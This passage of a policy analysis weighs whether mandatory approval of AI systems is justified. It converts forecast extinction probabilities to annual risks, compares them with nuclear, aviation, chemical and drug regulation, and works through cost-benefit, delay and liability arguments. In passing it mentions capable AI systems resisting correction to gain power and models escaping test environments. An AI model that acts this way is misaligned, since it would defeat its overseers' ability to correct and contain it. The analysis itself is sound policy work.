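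Aviation risk is usually measured per hour of flight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US rule that failures which would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Someone who flies 20 hours a year would face an annual risk of about 0.02 in a million from a failure that only just met this standard.

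American limits on cancer-causing pollution are usually based on the risk over a whole lifetime. When the Environmental Protection Agency cleans up contaminated land, it generally aims to reduce the added lifetime cancer risk to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Spread over 70 years, that is between 1.4 and 0.014 in a million a year, and the risk of death is lower because not every cancer is fatal.

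### The XPT estimates on the same scale

To compare the estimates from the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, with these limits, one has to turn a probability for the rest of the century into a probability per year. The simplest way is to assume that the yearly risk never changes. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Let h be the yearly risk. The chance of getting through T years without extinction is e^(−hT).
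2. This must equal 1 − p, where p is the probability of extinction over the whole period. Taking logarithms gives h = −ln(1 − p)/T.
3. From 2022 to 2100 is 78 years. For the experts' 3%, h = −ln(0.97)/78, or about 390 in a million. For the superforecasters' 0.38%, h = −ln(0.9962)/78, or about 49 in a million.

Extinction would kill practically everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly chance of dying in it. That probability can therefore be compared with limits on individual risk.

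| Limit or estimate | Original form | Chances in a million per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1,000 |
| XPT, median AI expert | 3% by 2100 | 390 |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 |
| XPT, median superforecaster | 0.38% by 2100 | 49 |
| HSE, new housing near a chemical plant | 10 in a million a year | 10 |
| US contaminated land, loosest target (cancer) | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1.4 |
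| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million a year | 1 |
| NRC, sudden death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of other accident risk | about 0.5 |
| US aircraft failure, for 20 hours of flying | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 0.02 |

The British limit for the public, above which a risk is unacceptable, is equivalent to 0.78% by 2100. The level that HSE considers broadly acceptable is equivalent to 0.0078%, or about 1 in 13,000. The experts' figure is almost four times the limit. The superforecasters' figure is about half the limit but 49 times the broadly acceptable level, so even this sceptical group's estimate would oblige a British factory owner to keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce the risk. An estimate of one in a million by 2100 is far below both levels.

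This comparison treats a chance of dying in an AI catastrophe like the same chance of dying in a factory explosion, and it never multiplies a probability by 8 billion lives. Someone who accepts the estimates and the British limits therefore needs no view about Pascal's mugging to conclude that the risk is too large to ignore.

The assumption of constant risk matters, though. Few people think AI was as likely to cause extinction in 2023 as it will be in 2050. If the experts' 3% all fell between 2040 and 2060, the yearly risk would be about 1,500 in a million in that period and zero otherwise. The superforecasters' figure for the same years would be about 190 in a million, also over the public limit. With that timing, a regulator would have no extinction risk to control today but would need working controls by 2040.

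The comparison also applies limits that HSE normally uses for one site or activity to the whole world's AI industry. If ten developers contributed equally to the experts' 390 in a million, each would impose 39 in a million, which is inside the tolerable region. This is a fair point in the industry's favour, but it carries little weight for a person who faces all ten risks at once. If one company is far ahead of the others, it may also create most of the risk.

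HSE also proposes that no major industrial site should have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Extending this limit to extinction is much harder to defend than the comparison with individual risk. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not even suit a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. If the permitted probability fell in proportion as the deaths rose, the limit for killing 8 billion people would be about one in 800 billion a year, and the superforecasters' estimate would be about 40 million times higher. That calculation is close to Pascalian, because the result comes almost entirely from the size of the stake.

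### Do the limits apply only to measured dangers?

One objection is that HSE can count gas deaths, but there is no comparable record for extinction caused by AI. A rule for handling a measured frequency of 1 in 10,000 may not apply to a forecaster's guess of 1 in 10,000.

The objection is right about gas, but not about several of the other dangers in the table. One aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so no manufacturer can show by observation that a new plane meets the aviation standard before it enters service. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of components. Cancer limits are based even less on counting deaths. A one-in-a-million estimate of this kind is an upper bound, according to Open University course material, and the actual risk is probably much lower and could be zero. Regulators often act on such estimates without being able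 to identify anyone the substance has killed.

HSE also has a procedure for dangers that nobody can assess by the usual methods. Officials write credible scenarios for how the harm could happen, then make assumptions about its likelihood and severity. As uncertainty grows, they move from assuming the most likely bad case towards assuming the worst possible one. If a chemical might cause cancer, for instance, they can assume that it does and control it strictly. HSE doesn't treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, although it gives some weight to a long and thorough search that finds no danger. The conference paper *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* likewise applies the three regions to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable".

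Britain has licensed activities whose measured risk was low. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, and ministers asked for a consultation on licensing companies that run caving, climbing and water sports. According to the consultation document, few people had died in such activities, and Britain normally reserved licensing for things like explosives, nuclear plants and some asbestos work. The public wanted licences anyway, and the rules took effect in 1996. The case shows that a regulator can require permission without a high estimate of risk, but it is poor support for acting before any harm, because the process began only after four deaths.

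A narrower version of the objection still holds. An aircraft engineer has tested the parts in her calculation, and a toxicologist has usually seen what a chemical does to animals. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% has no comparable test results. HSE requires more than a bare suspicion. The grounds it accepts include a close resemblance to something known to be dangerous, or a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm would happen, with peer review where necessary. Defenders of AI approval offer a theoretical explanation, in which capable systems resist correction because they need power to reach their goals. Critics don't think it is sound. They disagree about the quality of the theory, and the lack of a measured frequency doesn't settle that.

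Critics can also cite HSE's document, which warns that numerical estimates can mislead when officials rely on them alone, and says officials should also consider engineers' judgment and other information. Writing a law from the table above would go against this advice. The table is better evidence that the published estimates are not negligible than that any particular measure is right. A risk in the tolerable region calls for reasonable precautions, which might be audits and incident reports.

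### Nuclear power: licences before probabilities

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 established licensing for private reactors. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but did not define the phrase. According to the NRC's history, no method for calculating the overall safety of an ordinary power reactor existed until October 1975, so the United States licensed reactors for 21 years without one.

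Scientists in the mid-1950s knew how bad a reactor accident could be. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the government's committee on reactor safeguards, and the physicists Mills and Teller wrote a conference paper called *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*. They calculated that a large reactor produces about 100 kilograms of radioactive waste products a year, enough to bring a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres on each side up to the limit of safe exposure. They also reported that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences, and called it exceedingly lucky that a runaway reactor had not yet killed anyone. They could therefore describe how an accident would cause harm and how much, but had no record from which to estimate how often one would happen.

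In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory studied the worst case for a reactor accident in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) report known as WASH-740. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives the report's estimate as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The report's official abstract describes such an accident as "extremely unlikely". The AEC had polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but it admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

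The AEC's poll was a lot like an AI survey, in that experts gave numbers for an event that had never happened. But the AEC used its poll for the opposite purpose. Congress had already required licences, and the AEC used the one-in-a-million figure to calm people who had read about the 3,400 deaths.

Later attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident were unsuccessful. When Congress asked for an update of WASH-740 in 1964, a contractor with very little operating data concluded only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors running, that would allow two accidents a year. Another estimate, which mixed data with judgment, put the risk per reactor-year between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion. Wellock remarks that even at the highest risk in that range, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might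 have had one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

These figures differ by a factor of about 20 trillion. The XPT's non-zero estimates, leaving out the most extreme tenth, differ by a factor of 370,000. The United States required licences for reactors even though estimates of a probability differed as widely as they do in the AI debate. But the AEC left the numbers out of its licensing decisions because they were unreliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat estimates of AI extinction the same way.

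The Atomic Energy Commission judged each nuclear plant without estimating the probability of an accident. Engineers described a set of accidents that the plant had to survive, made pessimistic assumptions about how each would unfold, and required several separate barriers between the fuel and the public. An AI regulator could similarly test whether a model helps with a biological weapon or escapes from its test environment, without estimating the chance of catastrophe.

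This approach relies on anticipating the right accidents. In 1966 experts realised that the cores of the large new reactors might melt through the containment building, which had been the last line of defence in every scenario. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry could no longer say a disaster was impossible and had to argue that it was sufficiently improbable. Examiners of AI models may face the same problem, because a larger model might defeat a safeguard that worked on a smaller one.

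The Reactor Safety Study published the first full calculation of the risk from nuclear reactors in 1975, and the NRC summarised the risk to the public as comparatively small. Critics attacked the study's data and its comparisons with other dangers so fiercely that the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. Yet Wellock credits the study with identifying the kinds of weakness that led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year. Its account of how a reactor could fail was valuable even though its overall figure was open to serious doubt. Carlsmith's stepwise estimate for AI may have the same strength, though engineers could test valves and pumps far more directly than anyone can test his steps.

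Later events partly confirmed the fear. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 released large amounts of radioactivity. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so accidents of this size have happened about once every 10,000 reactor-years, roughly 100 times as often as the experts polled for WASH-740 expected. The comparison is rough because it rests on only two accidents, and the Chernobyl reactor lacked the containment building that American plants have. No American plant has had a release on that scale. Licensing may be part of the reason, in which case the good record doesn't show that the fear was exaggerated.

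The nuclear case differs from AI in two ways. Before 1954, American law gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, so licensing let companies into an industry that had been closed to them. An AI approval regime would restrict companies that are already free to build. Physicists also agreed about how a reactor could poison a city, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether a system could take power from humanity. The nuclear case is therefore a strong precedent for requiring permission when the probability of harm is unknown, but a weaker one when experts dispute the mechanism.

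### Modified organisms: consent before any known harm

Genetic engineering is a closer precedent for regulating a danger whose mechanism is disputed. In 1990 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted a directive on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment. Anyone planning a release had to send the national authority a risk assessment and wait for its written consent. A companion directive covered work with modified microorganisms in laboratories and factories, and HSE cites the British rules implementing that directive as a response to public concern.

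Researchers had been running field trials of modified crops since the 1980s, and none had caused a known disaster. No company in Europe or America was yet selling one. Nobody had a credible estimate of the probability that a modified plant would do serious harm. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* uses modified organisms as its example of a threat that the public perceives but does not understand. The Community justified the directive partly by arguing that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that their effects may be irreversible. Supporters of mandatory approval for AI make much the same argument about software that can copy itself.

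The worst fears about engineered crops have not come true for the ones farmers went on to grow. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no evidence that food from engineered crops was riskier than ordinary food. It did describe a serious farming problem in which weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides that farmers spray on some of these crops. Regulators had worried about this kind of ecological side effect, but it is far from a catastrophe.

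In 1986 the United States government decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to regulate genetically engineered crops. Americans soon ate far more engineered food than Europeans did, without visible harm, so the stricter European system probably prevented little illness. This doesn't show that review was pointless, because American officials also required permits for many field trials, and neither side released organisms designed to be dangerous.

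Critics of AI approval can reasonably cite this case as a warning, because the European Community acted on an unmeasured danger that turned out to be mostly small. But a legislator in 1990 could not have known that. If she had estimated a 2% chance of serious and irreversible damage, the absence of such damage since then would be little evidence that she was wrong. Whether the directive was justified also depends on how much was lost through delay, and the same is true of AI approval.

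### Medicines: approval after deaths

Both sides in the AI debate mention drug approval more than any other precedent, Hinton as a model and Krishnan as a warning. It is also the precedent in which evidence of harm came before regulation.

A 1906 American law punished companies for false labels but didn't require them to test medicines before selling them. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical, and sold it as a syrup. The syrup killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The following year Congress required companies to send evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company could begin selling the drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, a period the FDA could extend, so this was more like a waiting period than a full approval regime.

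Congress closed that gap in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Companies now had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, and had to show that it was effective as well as safe. The earlier, weaker law had still protected most Americans from thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA examiner, repeatedly found the evidence for the drug inadequate, and it never went on general sale in the United States.

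Untested medicines had already killed patients and injured children before the drug approval laws were passed. Companies and regulators have since had to withdraw even carefully tested drugs, which confirmed the danger. The drug laws therefore fit the critics' view that approval requirements should follow demonstrated harm, and anyone who calls for an "FDA for AI" is borrowing from a system created in response to such harm.

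Defenders of AI approval can answer that a country can recover from 100 deaths and change its laws, but cannot do so after extinction. That is true, but it matters mainly if the first major AI disaster would cause extinction. If smaller disasters are likely to come first, as some of the LEAP forecasters expect, Congress could tighten the law after each one, as it did with drugs. The thalidomide case also shows that a legislature can learn from harm in other countries, though with AI this could work only if the disaster stayed within another country's borders.

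The three cases show that governments have sometimes required permission before anyone could measure the danger, and sometimes only after people died. They don't show how often governments did either, because they leave out the many technologies, from early cars to social media, that companies could sell without prior approval. Critics who say that approval always needs a measured risk are wrong. Whether the nuclear and modified-organism laws were wise is harder to judge, and legislators who want to copy them have to make that case separately.

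### Proposed risk limits for AI

Some researchers want numerical limits for AI like the ones in aviation and nuclear power. Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, discuss three kinds of limit:

- **A compute threshold** counts the calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. Companies can measure this early, but it is a poor guide to danger.
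- **A capability threshold** describes what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Examiners can test for it, although they still have to infer how much harm would follow.
- **A risk threshold** states how likely a harm may be, and how severe. For example, releasing a model might be allowed to raise the chance of a given cyberattack by no more than a set number of percentage points.

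A risk threshold deals most directly with what a regulator cares about. But Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds mostly in the background, in roughly this order:

1. The regulator or company decides how much risk of a particular harm is acceptable.
2. Researchers map the ways in which a model could lead to that harm.
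3. They use the map to judge which capabilities would push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.
4. Examiners test each new model for those capabilities. If it has them, the company must put the safeguards in place before going ahead.

Koessler and colleagues say most industries compare risk estimates directly with their limits, but American nuclear regulation is an exception. The history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supports their account of nuclear regulation. In 1987 its safety advisers recommended using the new safety goals to judge whether the regulations were good enough, not to make decisions about particular plants, and the NRC supported the idea. A company that wants a reactor licence mainly has to comply with detailed rules, and the goals help officials decide whether those rules are strict enough.

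Writing the limit down first prevents a company from looking at its test results and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. A stated limit also leaves room to change the safeguards as people learn which ones work. But Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would have a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and nuclear reactor manufacturers argued about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when it was needed. General Electric put the chance of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". AEC staff thought that a shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and experts in three countries put the chance of the accident between 1 in 100 and 1 in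 10,000. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

The AEC could dismiss General Electric's number because the agency had some data on real failures and engineers who understood the equipment. An AI regulator would need the same, but for now most of the relevant people and data are inside the companies it would regulate.

A regulator could write the British public limit into an approval law, allowing AI as a whole to impose an extinction risk of no more than 100 in a million a year. The NRC's advisers once endorsed a principle that no single issue should take up more than about a tenth of a safety goal, so by analogy each developer might be allowed 10 in a million. No developer could prove that it met this limit, so requiring proof would amount to a ban, while accepting developers' own estimates would let all of them pass. For now, a numerical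 limit can be more useful as a basis for deciding how strict capability tests should be than as the test itself.

Official commitments have mostly relied on capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and could define them by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, has companies define levels of risk by capability and lets them add risk estimates. Amodei's outline of November 2026 also relies on capabilities. The draft bill that his company circulated does not set a complete risk threshold, because it gives numbers for the severity of the harm but describes its likelihood only with the words "foreseeable" and "imminent".

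Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, and call for a public discussion of the level. To set that level, a regulator has to weigh a model's harms against its benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and decide how to act when all of these are uncertain. A capability threshold doesn't avoid these choices, because whoever decides that a model is safe enough to release has accepted some chance that it isn't. The AEC accepted this kind of risk on the public's behalf for two decades, licensing reactors without ever stating how much risk it was accepting.

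## How likely must catastrophe be for approval to be worth its cost?

To decide whether an approval regime is worth having, a legislator can compare its cost with the losses she expects it to prevent. She needs four quantities:

- p, the baseline probability of catastrophe over some period
- r, the effect of the regime, which is the proportion by which it lowers that probability compared with the next-best measure
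- L, the loss if the catastrophe happens, in dollars
- C, the cost of the regime, including the benefits people miss because useful systems arrive late or never

Without the regime, the expected loss is p × L. The regime cuts the probability to p × (1 − r), so the expected loss falls by p × r × L. The regime pays for itself if that saving is larger than C. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

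p* = C / (r × L)

If the regime turns out to be twice as expensive or half as effective, the catastrophe has to be twice as likely to justify it.

### A worked example for the United States

Suppose the catastrophe is extinction and the calculation counts only Americans now alive. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For 340 million people, the loss L is about $4.8 quadrillion.

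Suppose also that approval costs $1 trillion over ten years, or about $100 billion a year, which is a third of one percent of American output. The values here are illustrative because nobody has measured C or r for such a law. The last two columns use ten-year probabilities of 0.39% for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters, converted from the XPT medians by assuming a constant yearly risk.

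| Effect of the regime (r) | Break-even probability over ten years | Experts' 0.39% | Superforecasters' 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | Passes | Barely passes |
| 10% | 0.21% | Passes | Fails |
| 1% | 2.1% | Fails | Fails |

A regime that costs $1 trillion is worth it if it removes at least 5% of the risk on the experts' figure, or at least 42% on the superforecasters'. If the regime removes 10% of the risk (r = 10%), it is worth up to about $1.9 trillion on the experts' figure and $240 billion on the superforecasters'. So a legislator who is sceptical about extinction could still support a cheap regime, and one who trusts the experts should oppose an expensive regime that removes little of the risk.

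None of these break-even probabilities is minute in the sense that matters for Pascal's mugging. The smallest is about 1 in 2,400.

Counting everyone in the world at the American value would lower the break-even probability at r = 10% to about 0.009%, well below the superforecasters' figure. But the legislator would then also have to count what people abroad lose when American AI arrives late.

### Can the value of a small risk be scaled up to everyone?

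Government economists derive figures like $14.2 million for preventing one death mostly from what workers and consumers are paid to accept small risks, as Sunstein explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. They don't ask what someone would pay to avoid certain death. If workers want an extra $1,420 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed, 10,000 of them receive $14.2 million in total, and on average one dies.

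Multiplying that value by 340 million seems reasonable here, even though the total is more than 160 years of American output and nobody could pay it. The example only requires spending $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per person. At the break-even point, that money buys each person a reduction of about 1 in 4,800 in the chance of dying over ten years, which is close to the size of the workplace risks used to estimate the $14.2 million.

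The method fails when the reduction in risk is large. If the baseline risk is 5% and the regime halves it, the same multiplication gives a value of $355,000 per person, about four times what the average American produces in a year. People can't pay that much, so an economist needs to replace the fixed price per life with a model of what people would give up to reduce the risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that people may accept a risk to themselves more readily than humanity should accept the same risk to everyone, because after an individual death other people live on and have children. If so, $14.2 million per person is too low. They also think decision-makers, such as political leaders and heads of AI companies, are probably unusually willing to take risks.

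Richard Posner, then a federal judge, used a much lower value in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which covers the dangers of asteroids, accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism (Parson 2007, *The Big One*). For the accelerator, he valued each life at $50,000 because the risk was so tiny. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a life isn't worth less because the chance of losing it is smaller.

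Valuing each life at $50,000 lowers L for the United States to $17 trillion and raises the break-even probability at r = 10% from 0.21% to 59%. But Posner was discussing a far smaller risk, and his reason for the discount doesn't apply to a risk reduction of 1 in 4,800, which people already pay for at work and on the road.

### What economists would spend

Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which Mises Daily mocked as an unintentional reductio ad absurdum of his kind of economics. At $50,000 per life, that figure corresponds to 12 billion lives, roughly twice the population at the time. But a government that spends nothing on preventing a danger has still decided how much prevention is worth. Andrew Leigh made a similar defence in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He accepted that nobody can calculate the odds of extinction as an insurer would,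 but said that dropping cost-benefit analysis would mean losing a disciplined way to account for so large a loss.

Posner also worked backwards from spending to the probability of catastrophe that would justify it. According to Reason, he valued a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. At that valuation, the spending would break even if it lowered the annual probability of the attack by 1 in 500,000.

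Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, made a fuller estimate that likewise doesn't depend on future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a package of measures costing up to $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

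1. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might arrive only after ten years. Discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

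With less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5-point reduction, they find benefits more than 20 times the cost.

This result does not by itself justify mandatory approval. The package consists mainly of vaccines, protective equipment, laboratory safety and monitoring for new diseases. AI research and governance account for at most $10 billion of it, and none of the measures stops a company from releasing a product. Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens that voters might reject, because it could cause people to miss out on cures and better goods.

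Their method can still be applied to approval. On their conservative assumptions, a regime costing $1 trillion would have to cut the ten-year risk by about 0.15 percentage points to be worth it. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century, or about 1% per decade. Approval would have to remove about 15% of that ten-year risk.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the pandemic to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

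Jones then models how much of its income a society should spend on safety over the ten years before a one-off risk of extinction. In the main case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable in principle, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of output every year. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average was 8.1%, but in a third of them the best choice was to spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best in the main case if the risk is only 0.1%.

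These percentages look too high on the draft's own figures. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at about 60% of one year's output, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's output and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 draft seems to count ten years of lost consumption as one. With that corrected, even the first dollar spent in the main case would return only about 40 cents, so the best choice would be to spend nothing. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

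He is still right that a 1% risk of death is worth a great deal to remove, but whether removing it is worthwhile depends on the price. At the official value of a life, cutting the risk to all Americans by 0.1 percentage points is worth $4.8 trillion. Shulman and Thornley think governments can buy that reduction for $0.4 trillion, but in Jones's main case it costs nearly $10 trillion. An approval regime that cost $1 trillion and removed a tenth of a 1% risk would be worth its cost, but the figure of a tenth is also an assumption.

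### What delay costs

Most of C would probably be delay. If approval pushes back every new AI system by one year, people get each year's benefits a year late, and the total loss over a decade is roughly what those systems would have contributed in the tenth year. A cost of $1 trillion therefore corresponds to a one-year delay of systems that would be adding $1 trillion a year by the tenth year. If they would be adding $5 trillion, the break-even probability at r = 10% rises to about 1%, and the XPT experts' figure no longer reaches it. A three-month review would cost a quarter as much as a one-year delay.

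Economists have studied this kind of loss for medicines. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since Congress tightened the law in 1962, and he blamed the law. The number also fell in Britain, so the law can't explain the whole American decline.

A later change, in 1992, gives cleaner evidence. Drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more examiners, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2005 that faster approval had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe had taken away at most about 56,000. Approval had evidently been too slow, but the FDA sped it up by hiring staff, without dropping the requirement. An AI regulator with enough examiners could avoid some of the harm from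 slow approval.

A bad drug harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. If a bad AI system could harm everyone at once, the case for faster approval would be weaker than it was for medicines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the harm from delay is far greater than the lost output. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people now alive and compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

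This result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be a third. Bostrom's figure also applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, whereas an approval regime would delay some systems and refuse others. When he allows for waiting while safety improves, he finds that the best delay is usually short. It is long only if the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but real progress.

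Still, his argument could justify rejecting an approval regime that delayed a cure for ageing. About 62 million people die in a year, or 0.78% of humanity. If the law delayed the cure by a year and removed 10% of the risk of extinction, the break-even probability would be 0.78% / 10%, or 7.8%. If a legislator thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the cure would have come a year earlier without the law, the break-even probability would be 0.78%. Both figures are above the experts' 0.39%.

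The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this case for speed in *Full speed ahead*, calling it "abhorrent" to accelerate AI under present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that people would cite the calculation as general support for going faster, even though it assumes away most moral and practical problems. The reply was that the interests of people now alive are one part of a fuller moral view and worth studying separately. That seems right, but it means the 97% isn't a recommendation. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

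How much faster growth is worth also depends on how much people gain from becoming very rich. Growiec and Prettner compare a world that never hands control to AI, and grows at 1.75% a year, with one that does and grows at 30%, but with some chance of immediate extinction. They ask how large that chance could be before a planner who cares about everyone's welfare preferred the slower world. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the answers are:

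| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Slowly: each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last (θ = 1) | 45% |
| Faster (θ = 1.5) | 0.28% |
| Faster still (θ = 2) | 0.001% |

The parameter θ measures how sharply the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If θ is above 1, the benefit of consumption has a ceiling, so explosive growth can't make up for much risk. Growiec and Prettner think values above 1 fit most of the evidence on individuals. But the range they consider includes both θ = 1 and θ = 2, and the answers at those two values differ about 40,000-fold. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones similarly found in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, that growth justifies a large risk only if θ is close to 1 or AI greatly lengthens lives.

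Critics who oppose approval by appealing to future abundance must also defend a contested estimate. They have to show that AI will deliver huge benefits soon, and that people will keep gaining from levels of wealth nobody has yet experienced.

### Why not rely on liability?

Even if the risk is high enough to justify some law, a lighter one might do nearly as well. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared safety rules set in advance with lawsuits after harm occurs. Lawsuits work better when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and they are cheaper to run because courts act only when something has gone wrong. But rules are better if a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue.

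Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, mainly because the company couldn't pay for all the damage. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it's worth, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a fix, even if the fix would prevent up to $100 billion in expected damage.

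Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but no insurer could pay out $100 trillion either. Courts could instead impose extra damages after a small incident, to reflect the larger disaster the company risked. This would give companies a reason to be careful before a catastrophe. But to set the amount, a judge would need an estimate of how likely the larger disaster had been, and such estimates are contested.

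Shavell's argument supports setting rules before harm occurs, but those rules need not require approval. A legislature could require audits, set safety standards with heavy fines, or give officials power to stop a system already in use. His point about knowledge also counts against approval, since the companies know far more about their models than officials do.

The break-even formula accounts for this by counting only the cost and risk reduction that approval adds to the alternative. Suppose audits would cost $100 billion and remove 8% of the risk, while approval would cost $1 trillion and remove 10%. Compared with doing nothing, approval breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 0.21%. Compared with audits, it costs another $900 billion to remove another 2% of the risk, so the break-even probability rises to about 0.9%. Supporters of approval have to explain why giving examiners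 a veto would reduce risk more than audits alone. The most plausible answer is that a company under pressure from its rivals will sometimes release a model that has failed an audit.

### How much would approval reduce the risk?

The effect of an approval regime depends first on what companies need permission to do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes approval to train a model, to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can copy once they are public), and to let customers use it over the internet. Requiring approval for training could also prevent a model from escaping during testing, but examiners would have to judge a model that didn't exist yet.

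Examiners also have to recognise a dangerous model, and their refusal to approve it has to stop the harm. Multiplying the earlier guesses for the law's survival (one half), detection (one fifth) and prevention (one fifth) gives an r of 2%. The break-even probability is then about 1%, more than twice the experts' ten-year figure.

Development could also move abroad. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules might deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much, because Britain can't control what other countries build. The United States has more influence, since many leading developers are American and foreign companies want to sell there. But if American developers moved their work abroad, that could still cancel the reduction in risk. Suppose a law prevents American work that accounts for 20% of the world's risk, and half of that work restarts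 in countries where it is twice as dangerous. The new risk abroad is 20% × ½ × 2, or 20%, so r is zero.

Even if no company leaves the country, an American law can delay AI development for only a limited time before a rival country catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader would therefore stay ahead through delays of a few months, but not through repeated long ones. An agreement between countries would ease this problem, but Bostrom warns that some might cheat or run secret programmes.

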